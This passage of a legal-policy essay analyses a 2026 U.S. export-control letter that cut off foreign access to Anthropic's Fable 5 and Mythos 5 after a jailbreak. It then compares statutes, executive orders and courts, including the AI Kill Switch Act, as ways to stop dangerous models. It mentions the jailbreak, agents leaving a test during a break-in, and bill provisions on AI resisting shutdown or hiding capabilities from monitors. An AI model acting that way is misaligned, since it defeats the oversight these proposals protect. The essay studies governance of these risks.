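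The government may also have had reasons unrelated to Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan cite reporting by *The Washington Post* that the NSA wanted emergency export controls before Fable came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Worry about who received Mythos would explain why Lutnick restricted both models, and export controls more usually address who receives a technology than whether it can be jailbroken.

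Others saw the letter as further punishment for the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth encouraged that view by writing that "every passing day" showed the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. His post is evidence of hostility within the administration, but Lutnick signed the letter, and a court would need evidence that Anthropic's speech caused him to act.

### How an "is informed" letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also serve military purposes. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. A company normally checks its product, destination and customer against these published rules to see whether it needs a licence.

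BIS uses an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for exports that the published rules may have allowed. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly often for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concerned particular customers, and many preceded a public restriction. They take effect quickly, so foreign buyers can't stockpile while officials write a rule. Lutnick used such a letter to cover every foreign customer of a product on general sale.

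He cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, dates from BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). It lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence end use" in certain countries, including China, Russia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. BIS defines this use narrowly. The item must help to develop, produce, operate or maintain certain military equipment, and that equipment must support a foreign military's intelligence organisation. The definition might cover a Russian military intelligence unit that used Fable to build a weapon, but it would not cover a criminal who used Fable to attack a hospital.

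News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the requirement as covering exports "to any destination worldwide", so it applied to a British bank as well as a Russian spy. Commerce could argue that Russian or Chinese agents can open accounts through friendly countries, and that a company unable to check nationality cannot keep them out. This is a reasonable argument for some restriction on Fable 5, but it is weaker for Mythos 5 because Anthropic knew which organisations had access to it. A judge might also doubt that a ban on every export counts as a requirement for "specific" exports.

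The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". But FindLaw's text of the statute applies this power to technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. Commerce's general exemption from the APA would not remove a comment period that the export statute itself requires. The government could reply that an interim control is of little use in an emergency if the public must comment first. The wording allows a control before a full regulation, but it seems to require the government to identify the technology first.

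Section 4817 also does not authorize controls on anything exempt under IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute, including "informational materials". Harvard Law Review treats that exemption as a limit on IEEPA that the export regulations lack. But because Lutnick relied on section 4817, a challenger could argue that the exemption applied to his letter too.

### Does answering a prompt export the model?

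The licence requirement applied only to exports, reexports and transfers. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export includes both sending an item out of the United States and releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export. It counts as an export because a foreign engineer who studies a blueprint in Texas can take the knowledge home. U.S. citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under this rule.

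Applied to four people who might use Anthropic's models, the rules give different results.

| Person | What the person receives | Commerce's legal case |
|---|---|---|
| A French engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco who works with the weights | The model itself | Strong: probably a deemed export |
| An Indian student in Boston who uses Fable | Answers | Weak, unless an answer contains controlled technology |
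| A Canadian programmer in Toronto who uses Fable | Answers sent abroad | Weak for the model, arguable for some answers |
| An American in Ohio who uses Fable | Answers | None, since no foreign person is involved |

The student and the programmer send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back. Neither sees the model's weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review compares this with cloud computing, which BIS long treated as a service outside its rules. In 2016 BIS also explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because a release must reveal the technology.

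The rule on software supports the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a tool converts it into object code, which computers run. The definition of a deemed export covers source code but expressly leaves out object code, even though a skilled engineer can recover some of the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, a Fable user's chance of learning something about the model should not make giving them access a release either. This comparison helps only with foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can be an export. The programmer in Toronto would have to rely on the fact that the model never leaves Anthropic's servers.

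Commerce's best answer is that users can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, have copied abilities from its models this way. Access can therefore transfer some of what makes a model valuable without moving its weights. But distillation takes many queries, so this is a better argument for limiting bulk use than for barring a student who asks a few questions. The copied model also has different weights from the original.

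In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) suggests a theory that avoids the problem of release. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item. If equipment for cyberattacks is controlled, an answer explaining how to build it might be controlled technology, and Anthropic clearly releases its answers to users. On this theory, Anthropic could need a licence to provide an attack plan, but not to answer unrelated questions.

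To justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would then have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers. The legal question would thus depend on how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides disputed. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their answers might help someone build. An answer the model has not yet written also looks like potential access, which BIS had said was not a release. Rozenshtein published his analysis the day before the letter's text became public, so he had to guess which provisions it cited.

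Anthropic could also have invoked an exemption for widely disseminated software. Commerce would answer that Anthropic sold access to Fable and never published the model. That is a good answer, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that giving people access to the model releases it to them.

The experts differ in emphasis. Rozenshtein found the legal framework "facially plausible", while Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Bullock objected that Commerce had used powers never designed for models that people reach over the internet. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which supports his view, since the bill would have been less necessary if Commerce already controlled remote access.

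### Objections from Congress and security experts

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, Sam Liccardo, Ted Lieu, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what facts supported a risk of military-intelligence use, whether other public models had the same ability, what Anthropic had to do to get the requirement lifted, and who would make that decision. They did not take Anthropic's side on the danger. They wanted answers by 26 June.

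Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director opposing the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included Moussouris, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the NSA. They argued that the order took a useful tool away from the people who repair software. According to SC Media, they called models of the Mythos class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

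That argument is awkward for Anthropic, which claims that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. The signatories may still be right about the jailbreak, because a narrow gap in Fable's safeguards does not necessarily expose everything Mythos can do. Their expertise on that question deserves weight, but they could not see any classified evidence the government had about foreign users.

Some critics of the letter still wanted the government to have the power to block AI models. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that officials must be able to do so in extraordinary situations. But he thought this decision did not follow a clear process that treats companies alike. Amodei himself had proposed a power to block dangerous models shortly before the letter arrived.

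### The terms of Anthropic's return

Anthropic trained a new safeguard that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The cost is that Fable now refuses more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic also published four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
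- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and competitors on a voluntary security and testing standard for frontier developers.

Anthropic says the commitments combine work it was already doing with new proposals. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick wrote that the company had also committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he did not elaborate. "Releases" could mean anything from giving the government early warning of a launch to giving it a say in whether the launch happens. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable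 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce lifted the requirement after Anthropic agreed to the security commitments. If the commitments were a condition of Fable 5's return, Commerce used an export licence to obtain testing access that President Trump's order of 2 June had left voluntary.

Commerce's later rule on remote access, from November 2026, covers rented computing power but does not settle when a model needs a licence. Commerce does not publish its letters, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether other developers have received similar ones. The House members had also asked about this. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 followed a request from officials and was announced on the same day as the partial return of Mythos.

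### Why no court ruled

Anthropic complied and negotiated, which made commercial sense because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and a lawsuit could have lasted longer than the talks. A licence application looked unlikely to succeed, because BIS reviews applications under § 744.22 with a presumption of denial.

One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The San Jose company, which makes software for lawyers, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion's developers included Canadians working from Canada, whom the directive covered directly. Legion called the harm to its business "existential" and asked the judge to set the directive aside. It could trace its loss to a government order more easily than a customer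 left off OpenAI's list could.

According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export statute and IEEPA and had violated the APA. Its better argument was probably that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers, because APA review of export controls is limited and the dispute over what counts as a release is mainly about what the law means.

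Legion dropped the suit after access returned. If it had continued, the government could have argued that the case was moot, and Legion would have had to persuade the judge that Commerce might do the same thing again. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that every company building on American AI still faces the threat of "arbitrary disruption". Commerce's reading of its powers remains untested in court, so the department can rely on it again.

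### Notice, reasons, generality and review

Anthropic could not have learned from any published rule that selling access to Fable might require an export licence. The June executive order had disclaimed mandatory licensing. Anthropic knew that officials worried about Mythos, but could not tell from this what they would forbid. Other developers could read the letter only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

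The government also gave few reasons. Lutnick named the legal provisions but did not explain how either model created a risk of military-intelligence use. Sacks's public explanation concerned a jailbreak in a consumer product, which is a different problem. This mismatch bears on Fuller's eighth requirement, that officials use a rule for its announced purpose. The government explained the withdrawal little better. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote on X about ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, but another developer could not learn from this what to fix.

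A letter to one company is compatible with the rule of law if a general rule guides it. An administration official outlined such a rule to Axios, saying that models at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration and that no other model had reached that level. If Commerce had published this standard with a way to measure a model's level, the standard would have been general even though only Anthropic's models met it at the time. Instead, the official described it anonymously to a reporter after the shutdown. Someone familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime".

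Anthropic had no hearing before a neutral decision-maker. It could speak to officials by phone before the letter and in meetings afterwards, and those talks led to a solution. But the officials who judged its arguments had also imposed the order.

### What delay might have cost

Suppose officials had been right that the jailbreak gave the public everything Mythos can do. If other disclosed flaws took 31 minutes each, as the one in Windows did, a single copy of the model could write about 93 exploits in two days, and an attacker could run many copies at once. Even exploits for known flaws could do serious damage, because many organisations are slow to install patches. Attackers would also keep any exploits they had saved before the model was withdrawn. A 30-day comment period would be far too long, and waiting through a weekend for a hearing might be reckless.

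This is a strong argument for stopping access first and hearing objections afterwards, but it does not explain why the reasons were missing or why the order had no end date. Officials had been discussing the problem since Thursday and could have added a page of unclassified explanation to Friday's letter. Lutnick could have stopped access just as quickly with a one-week order that required Commerce to justify an extension with test results.

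An order based on a mistaken fear also does harm. Defenders lost a tool for repairing software, and The Next Web reports that the British government's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models. A quick check by outside experts could have reduced this harm, and access could have stayed off during the check in case the models were dangerous.

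## Fixed rules, official discretion and statutes that combine them

Legislation, executive discretion and litigation differ in how well they guard against acting too late and against acting by mistake. Several proposals from 2026 would combine them by letting the government stop a model quickly, but only within limits Congress set beforehand.

### The case for legislation

The equal-treatment argument for statutes is that developers whose models are equally dangerous should have the same duties, and a statute imposes the same duties on everyone who meets its terms. That would make a statute fairer than a series of orders to individual companies. The best reply is that this holds only if the statute's threshold reflects how dangerous a model is. Two equally capable models can fall on opposite sides of a compute threshold, whereas an official who examines both can treat them alike. But the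 official has to examine both, and after the Fable 5 letter, according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability.

Legislators also publish a statute before it takes effect, so developers can plan around it and invest with some confidence. Critics answer that a published limit also helps anyone who wants to stay just inside it, as Nvidia did when it designed the H800 chip to fit the export controls. This is a good reason to keep a safety test's questions secret, but not to hide the requirement to pass it.

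The democratic argument for legislation is that how much risk of catastrophe people should accept in exchange for better medicine or software is a question of values, which experts have no special claim to answer. If elected representatives should settle such questions, a legislature is the natural place, because it includes the opposition. Defenders of executive power reply that voters also elect the President and can blame him personally, while members of Congress can blame each other. That reply is convincing when the President makes a decision openly, but much less so when an unelected cabinet secretary issues a letter under a statute that Congress passed for other purposes.

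The last argument is that an official who deals with companies one at a time can reward allies and punish critics. Legislators who write a general rule have less opportunity for favouritism, because the rule covers their allies too. However, a revenue threshold or an audit requirement may suit the companies that lobbied for it, and officials still choose whom to investigate under the law. Rivals can at least read a slanted provision in a bill and object before the vote.

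### The case for executive discretion

In *Federalist* No. 70, published in March 1788, Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's choice of a single President over an executive council. His argument is still the classic case for speed and secrecy:

1. A government needs to act quickly and secretly against some dangers, such as a foreign attack.
2. One person can act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than a group can.
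3. One person should therefore hold the executive power.

Both premises apply to a model that can write attack code in minutes. But Hamilton was comparing one President with several, not with a statute. He thought slow, quarrelsome debate suited a legislature because it encourages deliberation and restrains the majority. He also favoured a single executive because the public can see whom to blame. Officials lose that advantage when they act through private letters and phone calls. His essay supports giving an emergency power to one official, but does not show that the official should act without a statute.

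The need for secrecy also justifies less than officials may claim, because the government can publish an order, its legal basis and its end date without revealing what intelligence agencies know.

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule go further than Hamilton in *The Executive Unbound* (2010). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Legislators cannot foresee modern emergencies well enough to write detailed rules for them.
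2. When an emergency comes, the executive has the most information and acts first. Congress and the courts mostly give it new powers or defer to it.
3. Law therefore does little to restrain a President in a crisis.
4. Politics does restrain him, because a President who loses the public's trust can get little done.
5. It is therefore futile to demand tight legal limits on the executive, and less dangerous to do without them than many people fear.

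Posner and Vermeule's main examples are the attacks of September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. Both times, Congress gave the President broad new powers within weeks. They add that a President who wants to be trusted can bind himself, for instance by appointing members of the other party.

The claim about information is doubtful for frontier AI. Officials learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak because Amazon's chief executive mentioned it on a call. A statute that required prompt reports would make the executive branch better informed. The claim that law does little is only partly right. A judge blocked much of the Perkins Coie order in six days, but importers paid the emergency tariffs for about a year before the Supreme Court struck them down.

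The evidence on political restraint is mixed. Voters cannot judge a letter they have not read, and most have little reason to care about one company. But the letter on Fable 5 leaked within days, security experts and House members from both parties objected, and Commerce withdrew the requirement before any court ruled. Posner and Vermeule could fairly cite this as support for their view, although Anthropic's concessions may have mattered more than the criticism.

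Their first premise, that some dangers cannot be foreseen, is the strongest. No legislator in 2020 could have listed the ways an AI agent might misbehave in 2026. The best reply is that a legislature can define an emergency by the size of the harm, such as 50 deaths from any cause involving a model, and say in advance who may act if one is imminent.

### The case for courts and liability

The argument for courts is that judges can fit their decisions to the facts more closely because they have seen them. A judge hears evidence about a particular model, a particular injury and the precautions the developer could have taken, whereas a legislator has to sort models into categories before most of them exist. Negligence law also doesn't require anyone to predict how the technology will develop. Judges applied the duty of reasonable care to railways and cars, and they can apply it to AI agents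 without a new statute.

A reasonableness standard, though, moves the need to predict from legislators to developers, who have to guess what a judge will consider reasonable years later. Jurors who know that an accident happened may also overestimate how foreseeable it was. In addition, a court can act only if someone sues. If the harm is a catastrophe, the developer cannot pay for it, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

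### When a precise rule is worth writing

The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), proposed a way to decide how precise a law should be. In his terms, lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency decides much of what a standard requires afterwards. For example, a law that lists the tests a developer must run before release is a rule, and one that requires "adequate" testing is a standard.

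A rule costs more to write than a standard, because someone has to study the possible cases in advance, but it costs less to apply. Under a standard, companies pay advisers to predict how a court will rule, and the court then has to work out the answer. Suppose a testing rule costs $20 million to write and $0.5 million each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $2 million to write and $2 million each time. The rule costs $18 million more to write but saves $1.5 million per use, so the totals are equal at 12 uses, after which the rule is cheaper.

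Frequent events are a reason to choose a rule only if they are alike. If they differ, the rule needs a separate provision for each kind, and most provisions will seldom apply. This is why negligence law, which covers widely varied accidents, relies on a standard. Courts can make a standard more precise over time by publishing decisions, but not if most cases settle.

Ordinary releases of frontier models are frequent and similar. If five large developers each released four models a year, a rule that applied to every release would pass the 12 uses in this example in about seven months. Rules on what to test, what to publish and how soon to report are therefore probably worth writing. Dangerous flaws in released models are rare, and the next one may involve malware, a pathogen or a model that resists shutdown, so a standard such as "imminent catastrophic risk" suits them better.

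Every emergency order raises the same questions: who may issue it, how long it lasts, what the company must be told and who hears its objection. A legislature can answer these in a fixed rule even when it leaves officials to judge the danger under a general standard.

Kaplow's comparison does not justify unlimited discretion, because a standard is still a law and a court can later rule that an official misapplied it. The cost calculation also leaves out mistakes. A rule for a rare disaster may be worth writing even if nobody ever applies it, provided it causes developers to take a precaution they would otherwise have skipped.

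### One flaw under four instruments

Suppose a developer releases a model, and three days later outside researchers find a prompt that makes it write working attacks on the control software of water treatment plants. As far as anyone knows, no criminal has used the prompt. The developer thinks the researchers are exaggerating and keeps the model on sale. Under American law at the end of 2026, the instruments would compare roughly as follows.

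| Instrument | Time to act | Evidence required | Whom it binds | Remedy for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Months or years for a new law | Whatever persuades a majority | Every developer that fits its terms | Amendment or repeal; a constitutional challenge |
| Agency rule | Weeks at best, if a statute grants the power and the agency can skip comment; otherwise usually years | Reasons and a record that support the rule | Every developer that fits its terms | A court sets the rule aside, or the agency amends it |
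| Lawsuit | Days for a temporary order, months or years for a judgment | A threatened injury to the plaintiff, and a claim likely to succeed | The defendant | Appeal; sometimes money from a bond |
| Executive action | Hours | Whatever the law behind the order requires, which may be little | Usually one company | Withdrawal or a lawsuit; compensation is unlikely |

The existing state laws would help little. Under SB 53, a flaw that nobody has exploited is probably not a critical safety incident, so the developer would not have to report it. If the developer's published framework promised to withdraw a model in this situation and the developer did not do so, California's Attorney General could seek a penalty. None of the three state laws lets an official order the model offline. In the EU, the Commission could order the provider to restrict or recall the model.

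A water company could ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order. If the judge grants one without hearing the developer, it normally expires within 14 days, though the judge can extend it. The water company would have to show that an attack on its own plant was imminent, which is hard when the attacker is unknown. The company would also normally have to post a bond to compensate the developer if the order proved wrong. Federal agencies do not have to post bonds, so a developer is more likely to be compensated when a competitor or customer wrongly stops its model than when the government does.

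Only executive action could reliably stop the model on Thursday, and it may also require the least evidence from officials. Its legal basis would be uncertain, since an export-control letter like the one on Fable 5 does not apply to sales to Americans. Rozenshtein concluded from the Fable 5 episode that Congress will have to supply meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch off frontier models.

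### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. A sponsor's copy of the bill dated 13 July (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency.

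The bill covers an AI system if its development took more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary would update these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and then every year, which should make them easier to correct than SB 53's.

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to cut off a single user, end all access, stop the model from running or shut it down. This revives a requirement that California dropped after the veto of SB 1047. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. Any of these counts, if it happens outside red-teaming or other structured testing:

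- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

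The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that such an incident had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. It could slow a model down, switch off one capability or shut the whole system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users how the order affects them and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would have to verify the company's compliance and report to Congress on the reasons for the order.

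A company that defied the order could owe penalties of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. Thirty days of defiance could cost $600 million, more than the minimum revenue that brings a company under the bill. Other violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill does not forbid the court to suspend an order while it considers the petition, but the company would have to persuade the judges to do so. In April, Anthropic failed to persuade the same court to suspend its FASCSA designation. The bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting one, which is probably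 its most serious flaw.

The trigger is too narrow because it applies only after an incident has occurred, so the Secretary probably could not act on the water-plant flaw until someone exploited it. It is also too broad, because three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. An AI agent that ignored an operator's instruction at a power station could qualify even if an engineer stopped it immediately. The proportionality requirement would then be the main limit on the Secretary's response.

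Broadband Breakfast questions whether the bill would apply to the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could point out that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and it covers only technology that a company offers to others.

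Supporters argue that voluntary practice is not enough. A statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office points out that no law guarantees that developers can shut down a system that malfunctions. Another predicts that developers who can stop their agents will be able to release products faster and sell them in riskier markets. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* lists the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute among the groups in favour. It adds that the sponsors cited the June order against Fable 5.

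TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that a shutdown order could stop the services of businesses that build on frontier models, without warning. The bill would partly address this by requiring the Secretary to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. It would also let the Secretary require developers to be able to move customers to an earlier version of the model.

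By 19 October the bill had twelve cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November and apparently had not received a vote by the start of December.

The FRONTIER Act avoids some of these problems. The Secretary of Commerce could act once a catastrophic risk is imminent, without waiting for an injury, and the orders would expire. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the power also covers models a developer uses only internally, and that wilful violations would be crimes. It also finds a gap in the warning system, because only the licensed verifiers of about five very large developers would have to alert Commerce to such a risk, and the Secretary would have no duty to act on an alert.

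### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's draft bill

On 10 June 2026, two days before the letter on Fable 5 arrived, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government be able to block or deter a frontier model's release if it judged the risk unacceptable after testing by qualified outsiders. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted them tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts his proposal with one OpenAI had published eight days earlier, under which the evaluator could not block a release.

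In a framework released with the essay, Anthropic (2026) offered several ways to build in this protection. An agency could act only on listed grounds, not on its own view of the danger. Those grounds might include a missing evaluation, an evaluator who lacked independence or access, or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the developer's safeguards. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. It might also have to sue to obtain any remedy. If catastrophe were imminent, a provisional order could take effect before a court ruled, but it would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

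Limiting the agency to listed grounds protects against favouritism, because an official who dislikes a company cannot simply declare its model dangerous. But the limit also causes delay. In the water-plant case, the evaluators had already approved the model, so they would have to examine it again before the agency could issue a provisional order, though the order itself would then be quick.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Large developers can afford evaluations more easily than small ones. Anthropic's framework partly answers the charge, since it covers only developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

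A later draft drew the opposite complaint. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Commerce would have to convince a federal court before it could block a model. NDTV's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Its Own AI Safety Bill To Lawmakers* identifies the court as the federal district court in Washington. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to Commerce.

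| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| Trigger | An incident that has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
| Scale of harm | None for three kinds of incident; 10 deaths or $100 million for the fourth | About 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | About the same as the FRONTIER Act |
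| While the developer objects | The order stays in force unless a court suspends it | A provisional order can last 45 days | The model stays available until the judge rules |
| Other federal agencies | Keep their existing powers | Cannot restrict a model on these grounds | Cannot suspend a model |

Safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than the FRONTIER Act would. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". The draft also set no licensing standard for evaluators, and Charlie Bullock warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic itself had warned against "evaluator shopping" in June and suggested licensing as one answer.

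The strongest defence of the draft is Anthropic's experience. The company lost two products to an unexplained letter, so it has good reason to want a judge involved before an order takes effect. But a judge can also review a provisional order within days, which would give the company much of the same protection while the model stayed offline during the review. Anthropic has called the draft's wording on the preemption of state law "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

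### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, an essay of April 2026, recommend building the government's capacity to regulate before deciding how much to regulate. They start from five assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within roughly ten years.
2. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
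3. Nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
4. It will eventually need some governance, because it has military as well as civilian uses.
5. Capable institutions take years to build.

They infer that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly acquire expertise, information and flexible legal powers. Their suggestions include reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, security standards for model weights, government testing of models before release, and definitions that an agency can update. The AI Kill Switch Act follows the last suggestion by providing for yearly revision of its definitions.

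Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, presents the idea as a third way between regulating and not regulating. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in the debate's outcome. The idea fits Kaplow's analysis well, because a legislature that expects to know more in two years can avoid writing a detailed rule it might soon have to replace.

Opponents are most likely to reject the second assumption. Someone who thinks the next generation of models could cause a catastrophe has little reason to avoid strict rules in the meantime, and will want developers to prove that their systems are safe first. Sceptics of regulation, meanwhile, can doubt that these measures would impose only negligible burdens on companies. Mandatory testing, one of the listed options, could delay a release by weeks.

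Flexible powers also carry a risk. Officials can take a power that Congress meant for a future emergency and use it in an ordinary dispute, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the President can probably dismiss the head of the agency that holds it. Winter and Bullock could answer that officials who lack a suitable power may use another one instead, as they did with an export-control statute in June 2026. That answer supports creating the power, but also writing its limits into the same statute.

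### Lessons from grounding aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei uses as a model, already has an emergency power of this kind. If its head believes that an air safety emergency requires immediate action, the statute lets the FAA issue an order at once, with or without notice. The FAA must then immediately begin a proceeding on the emergency.

The FAA used its emergency powers well in January 2024, the day after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. It grounded about 171 aircraft with the same type of panel, left other versions of the 737 in service, and told airlines that each grounded aircraft could return after an inspection. It approved the inspection procedure on 24 January. Everyone could see which aircraft the order covered, why, and what would end it. Anthropic learned none of these things clearly from the letter on Fable 5, and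 a company that received an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would have no legal right to know what would end the order.

The earlier history of the 737 MAX shows that a regulator may not use a legal power it has. After a Lion Air crash killed 189 people in October 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on its software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed 157 people. China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. A statute for AI could reduce this risk by requiring the responsible official to answer a serious warning in writing within a few days, which the FRONTIER Act does not do.

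Aviation law also offers a better model for appeals. When the FAA suspends an airline's certificate in an emergency, the airline has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The Board must decide within five days, and if it finds no emergency, the suspension does not apply during the rest of the appeal. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same two deadlines but has the company appeal to the official who issued the order. A court would be a safer choice than another agency now that the President can probably dismiss the members of boards like the NTSB.

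The NTSB also investigates crashes and can compel testimony. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act would not give anyone a comparable power to investigate incidents, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act provides for subpoenas. It also cites the Cyber Safety Review Board, which an executive order established to investigate major hacks. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved that board in January 2025, during an investigation, whereas abolishing the NTSB would have required Congress to change the law.

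The comparison with aircraft has limits. Inspectors can check whether a panel's bolts are in place, while AI researchers still disagree about how to test a model for dangerous abilities. An official may therefore have to act on weaker evidence, which makes a short expiry date on the order more important for AI. An order to a developer also cannot stop people from running copies of a model whose weights they have already downloaded, whereas a grounding order keeps every aircraft it covers out of the air.
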